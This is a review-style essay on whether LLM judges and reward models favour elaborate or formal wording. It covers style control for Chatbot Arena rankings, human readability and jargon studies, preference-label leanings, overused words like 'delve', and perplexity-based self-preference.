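Another way to handle these overlapping influences is *style control*, which extends the Bradley–Terry model. Chatbot Arena already used that model to turn votes into a ranking, with one strength β for each chatbot. Style control adds a term for each measured difference in style between the two answers:

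P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁Δ₁ + γ₂Δ₂ + …)

Each Δ is the difference between the answers on one feature, such as length, measured in standard deviations. Each γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. A logistic regression estimates the strengths and the style weights together, and the adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

Suppose chatbot A leads chatbot B by 0.3 in strength, A's answer is one standard deviation longer, and the weight on length is 0.25. The model predicts that A wins 63% of the time, compared with 57% if the answers were equally long. The regression can separate the effects of strength and length only because each chatbot's answers vary in length. If every chatbot always wrote to its own fixed length, it would be impossible to tell from the votes whether a popular chatbot won because of its strength or its length.

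In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* applied the method to Chatbot Arena. LMSYS, the group behind the site, wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low when users' experience suggested otherwise. A similar regression had already corrected for length in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge. LMSYS controlled for length and for the number of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. It divided the difference between two answers on each measure by their total, (a − b)/(a + b), so that 20 extra tokens (words or parts of words) count for much more in a 20-token answer than in a 500-token one.

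Length had the largest weight, 0.249, enough to raise an even chance of winning to 56%. None of the three formatting features had a weight above 0.031. When LMSYS left length out, the weight on lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, because longer answers tend to have more lists. Leaving any feature out of the model, whether length or formality, can inflate the weights of features correlated with it.

After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in 2025 after the site became LMArena, added emoji and positive or negative sentiment to the list. Neither version includes formality or technical vocabulary.

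Researchers could easily add a term for formality to the model. They could then fit the model once to people's votes and once to an LLM judge's verdicts on the same pairs, and compare the two formality weights with length and formatting held constant. MultiPref has both human votes and LLM verdicts, and Findeis and colleagues have released their formality labels.

### Varied vocabulary in French votes

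*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) comes closest so far to applying style control to wording. It analyses human votes from Compar:IA, a French government site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. The results are not direct evidence about LLM judges, but they provide a human baseline for features that LMArena doesn't measure. The full model covers 127,092 votes on 116 chatbots and includes 13 features of formatting, length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure.

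The largest positive weight was on vocabulary variety, which the researchers measured with the moving-average type-token ratio. This is the proportion of different words in a 50-word window, averaged as the window slides through the text. Dividing the number of different words in the whole text by its total word count would penalise long answers, since every long text repeats words like "the". The moving average mostly avoids this.

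| Feature | Change in the odds of winning, per standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary variety | +16.8% |
| Bold text | +11.0% |
| Length | +8.3% |
| Average sentence length | +2.3% (not significant) |
| Kandel–Moles reading ease | −0.8% (not significant) |
| Flesch–Kincaid school grade | −3.7% (not significant) |

In an otherwise even contest, a 16.8% increase in the odds raises the chance that an answer with noticeably more varied vocabulary wins from 50% to only about 54%. The odds rise from 1:1 to 1.168:1, which gives a probability of 1.168/2.168.

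The readability results suggest, though only weakly, that French voters cared little about how hard an answer was to read. The model includes three readability formulas that measure much the same thing, so each weight shows only what one formula adds to the other two. Two of the three, Flesch–Kincaid and Coleman–Liau, were designed for English. Coleman–Liau had a weight of +3.4%, which Zilinskas and colleagues decline to interpret because the formulas overlap.

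When the researchers did not adjust for which chatbot wrote each answer, longer sentences appeared to raise the odds of winning by 23.7%. With that adjustment, the figure fell to 2.3%, because the popular chatbots happened to write longer sentences and voters liked those chatbots for other reasons. The estimate for vocabulary variety also fell, from 32.3% to 16.8%, but remained substantial. Neither Findeis and colleagues nor Wedgwood and colleagues make this adjustment, so their results for formality could shrink in the same way.

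The small role of sentence length also fits the study of British psychology assignments, in which sentence complexity and readability predicted the language models' marks but not the staff's.

The ratio used for vocabulary variety measures repetition and ignores register, so its result doesn't show a preference for formal language. "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" and the "hemodynamic homeostasis" version both have a ratio of 1 because neither repeats a word. Slang can be highly varied, and a very formal contract may repeat "the Tenant" in every clause to avoid ambiguity.

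French voters may simply have disliked repetitive answers. Variety mattered much more when answers were longer than the median (+16.5%) than when they were shorter (+4.5%), which would fit this explanation because long answers have more room for repetition. Varied vocabulary can also reflect content, because an answer that covers more specific points needs more distinct words to name them. The estimate was still +13.3% when the researchers excluded capitalised words as a rough way to remove names. But this leaves in most technical terms, so the researchers warn against calling the measure "richness".

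### Whether the adjusted rankings are better

Adjusting for all 13 features moved 36 of the 116 chatbots by at least ten places. GPT-5.3, which writes concisely, rose 43 places, and gpt-oss-120b, which uses heavy formatting, fell 48. The Compar:IA site has its own style control for length and formatting. In July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st.

That looks like an improvement to anyone who already believed GPT-5.3 was the best of these models. For independent evidence, Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For the 38 models in both, the unadjusted ranking correlated with the index at 0.72. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and adjusting for all 13 features lowered it to 0.64.

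The ranking adjusted for formatting did slightly worse than the unadjusted one on all seven ability tests with enough models to compare, and the fully adjusted ranking did worse on six. Most of these comparisons involve fewer than 20 models, and none of the differences is statistically clear. The results give no sign that the adjustment brings the ranking closer to ability, but they don't show that it moves it further away either.

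Style control can fail in this way because it removes everything that goes along with a style feature, including quality. If voters like thorough answers but don't care about length, the regression still gives length a positive weight, because thorough answers are usually longer. The adjustment then lowers the ratings of the most thorough chatbots. LMSYS raised a version of this problem in 2024, noting that a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. In the French data, chatbots that used more formatting also had higher unadjusted ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. This could be because formatting wins votes or because better chatbots format more, and the votes don't distinguish between the two.

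The benchmarks are an imperfect measure too, because they mostly test science, mathematics and code, while many visitors to Compar:IA want help with writing or everyday advice. GPT-5.3 is also missing from the comparison with the Epoch index, so it is unclear whether its rise to first place made the ranking more accurate.

Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that sites publish the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. They also suggest an experiment in which a site randomly adds or removes formatting without changing an answer's content.

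## How human readers respond to elaborate wording

An LLM judge that favours elaborate wording may only be copying human preferences, which isn't a bias if its job is to predict which answer people will choose. The evidence on human preferences is mixed so far. Readers in the jargon test chose the jargon version only about a fifth of the time, while the people who voted on the MultiPref answers slightly favoured the more formal one. But a vote on a whole answer doesn't show how the wording affected the reader. Psychologists have tested this more directly by giving people similar content in easier and harder words.

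### Long words and the impression of intelligence

In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) reports that 86% of 110 Stanford undergraduates admitted to using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. He then ran three experiments on other Stanford students to test whether this works.

For the first experiment, he took extracts from personal statements for graduate study in English literature and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with its longest synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus. Each student read one version, decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence in the decision. For the second, he used two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, one harder to read than the other, and told only half the students that Descartes was the author. For the third, he reversed the first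 experiment's method, replacing the long words in a sociology dissertation abstract with short ones.

| Text | Students | What they rated | Plainer version | More complex version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal statements | 70 | Admission, −7 to 7 | 0.67 | −2.1 |
| Descartes, named | 39 in both rows | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| Descartes, anonymous | | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.7 | 4.0 |
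| Sociology abstract | 85 | Author's intelligence, 1 to 7 | 4.80 | 4.26 |

The plainer version did better every time. A thesaurus often suggests words that don't quite fit, so the complex personal statements may have been clumsy as well as complex. Clumsy wording can't explain the sociology result, because there the thesaurus produced the plain version and students still thought its author more intelligent.

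Oppenheimer calls the effect "extremely robust", which is too strong. For the personal statements, he reports F(2, 70) = 2.46, which gives a p-value of about 0.09, although the paper reports it as below 0.05. The p-value is the chance of differences at least this large if wording had no effect. A simpler test for a downward trend gives a p-value of about 0.04. The p-values are about 0.06 for the Descartes result and 0.05 for the sociology result. Three borderline results in the same direction are better evidence than one, but no independent team seems to have published a direct replication.

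Psychologists have reported a related finding, that people prefer scientific explanations padded with irrelevant details from a more basic science. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one attempt to repeat that result, which failed.

Oppenheimer's explanation is that people use the ease of reading a text as a clue to its author's ability. When he printed a personal statement in a font that was hard to read, readers' average rating of the author's intelligence fell from 4.50 to 4.04. When low toner made the text hard to read, the rating rose from 4.0 to 5.0, though only 27 students took part. He suggests that these readers could see the printer was to blame and overcorrected for it.

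If the explanation is right, people and LLM judges could easily differ. A rare word takes a person some effort to read, and that effort seems to lower their opinion of the writer. A language model processes "normotension" in much the same way as any other word, so a judge may not experience anything like that effort.

### Liking a text, trusting it and understanding it

Readers can admire, believe and understand a text to different degrees, and *From Complexity to Clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) measured several of these reactions to the same summaries. It compared short summaries that scientists had written for non-specialist readers of the journal *PNAS* with GPT-4's summaries of the same papers. GPT-4's versions used more common words and were easier to read, but they scored about the same on an index of formal, analytical style (92.7 against 92.3). The study therefore compares complex with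 plain wording at a similar level of formality.

In the first experiment, 274 people rated the writers of the plain summaries as more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent. In the second, 250 new participants read summaries from a larger set of papers. They also rated the writers of the plain versions as less intelligent, but the differences in credibility and trustworthiness were no longer statistically significant. They understood the plain versions better, as measured by a multiple-choice question and their own summaries of what they had read.

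The comprehension result fits the trial in which patients understood their health records far better once the abbreviations were spelled out. The result's one weakness is that GPT-4 and GPT-4o graded the participants' summaries. The two models weren't told which version each person had read, but people who read GPT-4's text may have echoed its phrasing, and the graders may have scored that phrasing higher.

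The result for intelligence is the opposite of Oppenheimer's. This could be because his long words were mostly pointless synonyms, whereas a technical term in a *PNAS* summary may be a real sign of expertise. The two sets of summaries also had different authors and may have differed in content, so wording may not be the only cause of the result.

A developer who wants a judge to match people therefore has to decide which human reaction to train it on. A judge trained on which author Markowitz's participants thought was more intelligent would learn to favour the complex summaries, while one trained on their comprehension scores would learn to favour the plain ones. Most preference data record only which answer people chose, and that choice can reflect all of these reactions at once.

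Readers can trust plain wording too much as well. *A new dimension of simplified science communication* reviews research on the "easiness effect", in which simplified information seems more credible than it is. Non-experts who read an easier text also tend to feel surer of their own judgement and less inclined to consult an expert. A language-model judge with the same bias would give too much credit to false answers in plain words.

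### Advice from a chatbot and advice from a lawyer

In one set of experiments, people seemed to trust the text that was harder to read. For *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2025), three British lawyers and ChatGPT-4o answered the same 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. People without legal training then rated, from 1 to 9, how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

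When 50 participants didn't know who had written the advice, they rated ChatGPT's 7.23 on average and the lawyers' 6.74. A repeat with 78 new participants found a smaller gap, 7.08 against 6.82. Another 50 participants knew the source, and their ratings of 7.42 and 7.30 did not differ significantly. Knowing that a lawyer had written the advice seems to have made up for whatever readers liked less about the text.

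ChatGPT's answers were shorter than the lawyers', averaging 124 words against 170, but harder to read. They averaged 72 on Lix, a formula that adds the average sentence length to the percentage of words with more than six letters, while the lawyers' answers averaged 57. Schneiders and colleagues suggest that readers may have mistaken complexity for quality, but they didn't test this, and the answers differed in many other ways. The researchers note that language models often sound overconfident, while lawyers tend to hedge and rarely give one-paragraph answers. The lawyers were also unpaid, and because there were only three, one person's style could have had a large effect.

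If readers mistake complexity for quality, then among the lawyers' 18 answers alone, the more complex ones should have higher ratings. This would be a simple first check because the ratings for each answer are public. A proper test would give people the same advice in plain and complex wording.

Schneiders and colleagues didn't check whether the advice was correct, and in one example ChatGPT's may have been wrong. A user asked about a ticket under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated that name and explained what the section prohibits. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers something else. If readers preferred ChatGPT's answer here, a language-model judge that agreed with them would match the human baseline but might still be favoring an answer about the wrong law.

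### Whether judges can recognise plain wording

Models can tell plain wording from elaborate wording, at least in clear cases, so a judge that mishandles register in those cases probably isn't failing to recognize it. *Casual as an Anchor* (2026) gave GPT-4o sentences that human annotators had rated as very formal or very informal, and the model classified 98% of them correctly.

Finer distinctions are harder, and the results depend on the language. In *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and people scored the formality of 30 texts in each of four languages. The model's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.80 in German and 0.77 in English, but only 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. People didn't fully agree with each other either, with correlations of 0.81 in English and 0.62 in Hebrew.

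The usual substitute for human judgments of readability is a formula based on word and sentence length. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight formulas and five language models with people's ratings of 60 summaries of scientific papers. The most popular formula, Flesch–Kincaid, correlated with the human ratings at only 0.16, and the best formula at 0.37. All five models did better than every formula, with correlations from 0.45 to 0.56. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest, but with 60 summaries its true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.36 to 0.71.

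Readability formulas make mistakes because they count letters and syllables without regard to meaning. One abstract in the study is about measuring "GCDC" in the blood of patients with jaundice. The abbreviation stands for glycochenodeoxycholic acid, which the text never explains. Flesch–Kincaid put the abstract at a tenth-grade level, partly because abbreviations are short, while Llama 3.3 gave it 1 out of 5 for ease of reading. The same problem could affect experiments that use such formulas to define their versions, as Walsh and Ivan did with student answers.

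Belem, Glenn and colleagues (2025), in *Readability Reconsidered*, tested the same Llama model on five sets of texts. Three ways of prompting it took the top three places, on average, among 23 measures of readability. But readability differs from register, since a plainly worded account of quantum mechanics can still be hard. When the researchers analysed why people had called 90 explanations easy or hard, wording was the most common reason, but people also mentioned helpful analogies and the stage of education at which students meet the topic.

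The models' scores can also be coarse. When Belem and colleagues had Llama rate school science texts from 0 to 100, 81% of its scores fell on three values. A judge like that could easily give two versions of an answer the same score even if one was noticeably plainer.

Ranade's MIT thesis, *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for the Assessment of Subjective Qualities* (2025), found that language models tend to write more formally than asked and to overestimate the formality of text they judge. Writing too formally produces stiff answers, but a judge that overestimates the formality of every text by the same amount will still rank two versions correctly. The tendency may not be universal, since GPT-4o-mini's average formality scores in *A Universal Vibe?* were within 0.10 of people's, on a scale from 0 to 1, in all four languages.

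### Whether a text suits its reader

Recognising that a text is simple is easier than deciding whether it is simple enough for a particular reader. For *German4All* (Anschütz, Pham and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 rewrote more than 25,000 German Wikipedia paragraphs at five levels, from level 1, for people with reading difficulties, to level 5, for academic experts. Google's Gemma 3 27B then judged whether each version was too easy, too complicated or appropriate for its level. Gemma tended to call level 1 texts too easy and level 5 texts slightly too complicated. Anschütz and colleagues conclude that Gemma was rating the complexity of each text rather than how well it suited its readers.

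That is probably right for level 1, where a text is supposed to be very easy, but it is less clear for level 5. One example about the Grammy Awards, translated into English, contains the sentence "the accolade was ultimately bestowed upon the album". An academic can understand that but doesn't need such elaborate wording, so a judge could fairly call it too complicated for any reader.

People found the question hard too. Sixteen German-speaking volunteers rated a sample of the texts, and their agreement was 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.45 when the researchers ignored differences of one step. The volunteers were well educated, so they were guessing what someone with reading difficulties would need. Gemma's task was harder because it saw each version of a paragraph separately, while the volunteers saw all five in order.

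A judge may score plain wording lower even if it recognises it perfectly, because recognising a feature and rewarding it are separate steps. For instance, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured richer vocabulary in research papers only when the researchers told it to weigh style.

To separate recognising elaborate wording from rewarding it, experimenters could ask a judge two questions about the same pair of answers: which is easier for the intended reader, and which is better. If the judge identifies the plain version 95% of the time but prefers the elaborate one 70% of the time, its problem is the credit it gives to elaborate wording, and more practice at recognising register wouldn't help. If it identifies the plain version only half the time, telling it to ignore elaborate wording is unlikely to do much, because it can't reliably tell which version is elaborate.

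### When a technical term earns its credit

Some technical words express things that plain words can't. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that features become common in a register because the situation demands them, and specialists' situations demand precision, among other things. Oppenheimer, who tested needless complexity, similarly concedes that a long word may well impress readers when it is the best word for the purpose. He adds that experts may find jargon easy to read and take its absence as a sign that the writer is an outsider.

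In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries*, Im and Färber (2026) had GPT-4o-mini simplify summaries of computer science papers and asked scientists and engineers from other fields to compare the versions. In 73 of 92 judgements, the readers found the simplified version easier to understand. But the simplification sometimes lost information. In one summary, "latent variables" became "hidden elements". A latent variable is a quantity that a statistical model infers because the data don't record it, and "hidden elements" is too vague to convey that.

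Computer scientists then edited the simplified summaries, and not all of their changes restored precision. In a summary about a dictionary for computers, GPT-4o-mini had changed "syntactic information" to "grammar information" and "approximately 38,000" to "about 38,000", and the experts changed both back. Restoring "syntactic" made the summary more precise, because "grammar" can also cover the forms of words, but "approximately" means the same as "about" and is only more formal.

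The same comparison works for an LLM judge's verdicts. If replacing a technical term with a plain one leaves every claim unchanged, the technical version deserves no extra credit for its wording. For almost any reader, "normotension" deserves none, because "healthy blood pressure" makes the same claim. A physiologist does need "adipocyte lipolysis", though, since "weight loss" doesn't name the process.

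Writers can often keep a precise technical term for specialists and explain it for other readers. One of the summaries that Cachola and colleagues used introduces "acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS)" and immediately calls it "a very serious lung disease". Readers rated that summary 4.05 out of 5 for ease of reading, although its Flesch–Kincaid score was at college level.

### Naming the reader in the rubric

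Whether a term is needed depends on the reader, and a rubric containing only "reward clear writing" doesn't specify who the reader is. For the exercise question, a better instruction might be: "The reader is an adult with no medical training. Give credit for a technical term only if plain words would change the claim."

Some evidence suggests that more specific instructions help. In the study by Cachola and colleagues, the best of the three prompts told the model to assume an adult reader and defined the ends of the scale as text that needs expert knowledge and text that the general population can read. It also told the model not to use readability formulas, so the description of the reader may not be the only reason it did best. Ranade found that both people and models did significantly better with a reference scale for formality. The German results suggest that describing the target reader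 isn't always enough, and example texts for each level might give a judge a firmer basis for comparison.

Scoring accuracy and clarity separately would also make the effect of wording easier to see, because a developer could check whether elaborate wording raises the accuracy score, which it should not affect. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) tested models on graduate students' essays in English as a second language and found that models assessing one criterion at a time tended to agree more with human graders.

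These studies measured how well models rate readability, formality and student writing. They don't show that naming a reader stops a judge from rewarding elaborate wording in its overall verdict. A developer could test this by changing only the reader in the rubric, from a patient to a cardiologist, and grading the two exercise sentences again. The "hemodynamic" sentence should score lower when the reader is a patient. If it gets the same bonus for both readers, the judge is rewarding the wording regardless of who reads it.

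## Where the preference comes from: evidence from training data

If a judge rewards elaborate wording, it must have learned to do so in training. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, and it could pick up the preference there if formal writing in that text is associated with quality. During post-training, developers adjust the model using preference labels, which record which of two answers someone liked better. These labels could also teach the preference if the preferred answer tends to be the more formal one. Judges might also favour text that resembles their own output, which is often fairly formal.

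### Quality filters in pretraining

Developers usually filter web pages before pretraining. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt the filter for GPT-3. This simple classifier is trained to distinguish books, Wikipedia articles and a selected set of web pages from a random sample of the web. The rebuilt filter classified 91.7% of new text correctly. A page's "quality" score is the estimated probability that it belongs to the first group, so it measures how closely the page resembles those sources. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) warns that such reference collections are unlikely to contain every kind of good text. A clear, casual explanation on a forum could easily get a low score.

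But a page can resemble Wikipedia without being formal. *AboutMe* (2024) found that filters favoured individuals' web pages over organisations', although it had predicted the opposite because organisations can afford professional editing. This was partly because organisations dominate the topics that score badly. If filters sort pages by topic as much as by style, they are only weak evidence that pretraining favours formal wording.

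A filter also affects only which text a model is trained on. It doesn't label the remaining text as good, so filtering might make formal prose more familiar to a judge without training the judge to treat it as better.

However, leanings from pretraining can survive later training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every word in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement, such as "success", higher than models built on Google's Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher.

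To check that the base model was responsible, Christian and colleagues trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical preference data. The gap between the two sets of models narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. It remained after training on the 77,000 pairs in Skywork, the collection used to train the four reward models in the jargon experiment. In tests with another collection, reducing the gap substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

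A preference for formal wording could therefore also persist through Skywork training. However, Christian and colleagues tested values, not register, and they consider preference training effective at changing style and tone. The jargon experiment allows a quick check, because two of its reward models are built on Gemma and two on Llama. If the two pairs scored jargon differently, the base models would probably be the reason.

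### A small lean in the labels

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the preference in the training labels. In a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one had structured formatting, they chose it 65.5% of the time.

A lean of 4.4 percentage points could be chance unless at least about 500 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon. The labels are also not purely human preferences, because Skywork combines several datasets, some built with the help of language models.

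Even if the lean is real, annotators may not have liked the jargon itself, since answers with technical terms may be more accurate or thorough. When Bharadwaj and colleagues rewrote answers to vary the jargon, readers preferred the jargon version in only 20.9% of pairs. That study used different readers and questions, and the rewriting may have made the jargon more noticeable, but the contrast suggests that the annotators were rewarding something that tends to come with jargon.

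A reward model has no access to annotators' reasons for preferring an answer. If annotators prefer technical answers because they are accurate, and technical words are easier to detect than accuracy, the model can learn to reward technical wording.

Other human votes, such as those on the MultiPref answers, also lean at most modestly towards formality. In a general sample of votes from Chatbot Arena, Findeis and colleagues found that voters most favoured structured formatting and verbosity, and that formality wasn't among the top five traits.

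### How a small lean can become a strong rule

Suppose that annotators choose the jargon answer 54.4% of the time and everything else about the two answers is equal. To reproduce that rate, a Bradley–Terry reward model needs to score the jargon answer higher by

ln(0.544 / 0.456) ≈ 0.18.

That lead accurately reflects the labels, but any constant lead, however small, produces a skew rate of 100% when the answers are otherwise equal.

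Training a new model on these scores can turn the lean into a habit. The usual method raises the reward while keeping the new model close to the old one. In the ideal case, as Christian and colleagues explain, the result is

P_new(y | x) ∝ P_old(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)),

where x is the question, y is an answer, r is its reward and β sets how hard the training pushes for reward. If the old model was equally likely to write the plain and jargon versions, the odds of jargon become exp(0.18β) to 1. At β = 1, the new model writes the jargon version about 54% of the time, just as often as the annotators chose it. At β = 20, it does so 97% of the time.

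The reward models in the jargon experiment don't seem to have learned such a rule. They picked the jargon version 47.5% of the time, so they didn't amplify whatever preference for jargon the labels had.

The paper's best-known correlations are averages across length, structure, flattery, vagueness and jargon, so they don't isolate the effect of jargon. On the rewritten pairs, these features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Structure alone could raise the first figure considerably, since the reward models chose the structured answer 89.5% of the time.

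When a feature is either present or absent and the order of the answers is balanced, the correlation roughly converts to the register effect. For jargon, that effect was about −0.05 for the reward models and −0.58 for the readers. By this estimate, the positive average comes entirely from the other features, and people's dislike of jargon is much stronger than −0.12 suggests.

Retraining the same models on pairs that penalise jargon makes them choose jargon less often. This shows that labels can change the preference, but not that labels created it.

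### Overused words

Chatbots are known for overusing words like "delve" and "underscore". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether preference training could be the reason. They had two versions of Llama 3.2 continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. The Base version was only pretrained, while the Instruct version was also post-trained. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the Base version's text and 51.4 in the Instruct version's. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9.

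Post-training includes more than preference labels, so Juzek and Ward also tested whether people like the overused words. They had Llama Instruct write many versions of the same abstracts. For each of 30 abstracts, they paired a version containing many of the words with one of similar length containing few. They recruited participants from countries such as Kenya and the Philippines because technology companies often hire annotators in the Global South.

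After exclusions for inattention and speed, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the overused words. Juzek and Ward call this highly significant, but in their main test they treated all the choices as independent, even though each person made up to 20 of them. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between abstracts, but used it to test whether the preference rate differed from zero instead of from 50%. That model's standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, and the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

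The result also depended on which overused words the text contained. Participants chose the version with more overused words 54.5% of the time when it didn't contain "nuanced", but only 46.6% of the time when it did. Juzek and Ward noticed this after the experiment and suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out. If so, a reward model trained on older labels may keep rewarding a fashionable word after people notice it and stop preferring it.

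### Answers that use "rather than"

In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found "rather than" about seven times as often in language-technology papers from 2026 as in those from 2019. To see whether preference labels reward the phrase, they analysed four datasets used in post-training. In their analysis, an odds ratio above 1 means that answers with the phrase were more likely to win, with length held constant.

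| Dataset | Who chose | "rather than" | "instead of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 | 1.23 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 | 1.31 |

People rewarded "rather than" more than the LLM judges did, so the judges can't be the only source of the habit of using it. An odds ratio of 1.24 would raise a 50% chance of winning to about 55%.

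The comparison with "instead of" is more relevant to register, because "instead of" means nearly the same as "rather than" but is slightly less formal. People tended to favour answers with either phrase, while GPT-4o favoured those with "rather than" and marked down those with "instead of". GPT-4o may have a slight preference for formal wording that people don't share. But writers use the two phrases in somewhat different sentences, and the answers may have differed in other ways.

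Zamaraeva and colleagues also tested four reward models on 424 sentences from research papers. They scored each sentence with its "rather than" clause, without the clause, and with another clause of the same length in its place. In terms of the exercise example, the three versions might be:

- Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure rather than curing hypertension.
- Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure.
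- Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure in most healthy adults.

All four reward models preferred the "rather than" version to the shortened one, but adding the replacement clause instead produced 54% to 70% of the same gain in score. Most of the apparent preference for the phrase was therefore a preference for more text. The original still beat the replacement in about 70% of cases, but each sentence had only one replacement, so the models may have been responding to the clause's content instead of the contrast.

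Three of the four models gave extra credit to the clauses that one of the human annotators found annoying. The other annotator's labels showed no such pattern, and the two seldom agreed on which clauses were annoying.

### Text that a judge finds easy to predict

According to the familiarity hypothesis, judges favour text that they can easily predict. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity:

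perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i based on the tokens before it. If each token had a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. Lower values mean more predictable text, and a model's own output usually has low perplexity because the model tends to choose words to which it gives a high probability.

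*Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) found an early sign of this bias. The summaries GPT-4 rated highest had lower average perplexity than the ones experts rated highest. GPT-4's ratings also tended to be lower when the source document had high perplexity, even though that isn't a property of the summary. The experts' ratings showed no such relationship.

In the main test, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with human votes on 33,000 Chatbot Arena conversations. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred another model's.

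GPT-4's perplexities weren't available, so Wataoka and colleagues used open models to look for the cause of self-preference. Most of these judges favoured the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the one more predictable to them, and several did so more strongly than people. For most of them, it made little difference whether they had written the answer themselves. Later tests with Llama 2 and Llama 3 models also showed a stronger preference for predictable text than people have. If this is right, judges favour their own answers mostly because the text is familiar to them.

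The later paper *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* found that, on average, 89.6% of the self-preference in earlier experiments came from judges' uncertainty about which answer was better. Self-preference may therefore be much weaker than the early results suggested, which leaves less for familiarity to explain.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested the hypothesis using only the quarter of answers that each judge found most predictable. If familiarity were the whole cause, the self-preference ratio in this group would be 1. It was 1.03 on health questions, which fits the hypothesis well, but 1.48 on programming tasks. Self-preference was also much clearer when a judge recognised its own output, which suggests that recognition matters as well as predictability.

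### Separating familiarity from register

Elaborate wording is often familiar, but not always. "Exercise plays a crucial role in maintaining overall health" and "Exercise conduces to healthful blood pressure" are both formal, but the first is very predictable and the second is surprising. A judge that rewards elaborate wording should favor both sentences, while one that rewards familiar wording should favor only the first.

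Familiarity could help explain why Llama and Qwen marked down casual essays, if text-message spelling is rare in the essays they learned from. It does not explain well why GPT models rated Heilig's pseudo-literary nonsense highly, since the nonsense was presumably much harder to predict than his plain sentences.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI AI Bias*, give another reason to doubt that familiarity fully explains the preference. They asked language models to choose between products described by people and by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. GPT-3.5 chose the product with its own description over the one with a human description 70% to 74% of the time, depending on the prompt used to write the description. When GPT-4 wrote the description, GPT-3.5 chose it over the human one about 90% of the time. If familiarity alone explained the preference, GPT-3.5 should have favored its own descriptions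 most strongly.

Human research assistants preferred GPT-4's product descriptions only 28% of the time, so the models' preference for them didn't simply reflect human taste. For summaries of research papers, people chose GPT-4's version 60% of the time, and most of the models chose it 70% to 82% of the time. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of formal wording, because the descriptions may also differ in detail and salesmanship.

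*Fairness or Fluency?*, a study of language bias, shows how to separate the two influences. It had a judge compare answers in English and Chinese, and found correlations of about −0.3 to −0.4 between the judge's preferences and the difference in perplexity, so perplexity accounted for at most about 16% of the variation. At the same difference in perplexity, the judge was still more likely to choose an English answer when the alternative was in Chinese.

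Researchers could do the same with plain and elaborate versions of an answer by fitting

P(elaborate version wins) = σ(b + cΔ),

where Δ is the difference in log perplexity. The value of c would show how much predictability matters, and b would show the register effect when both versions are equally predictable. None of these studies has made that comparison. The rewritten pairs from the jargon experiment would be a good place to start, because Bharadwaj and colleagues have released their data and anyone can compute perplexities with the open Gemma and Llama models.

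### The training loop

A judge's preference for elaborate wording could reinforce itself. A model trained on the judge's scores will write more elaborately, and if its answers are used to train the next judge, that judge will assign elaborate wording a higher probability.

Evidence on whether preference models reward elaborate wording is mixed. The reward models in the jargon experiment were nearly neutral, but the four that Zamaraeva and colleagues tested rewarded the phrase "rather than".

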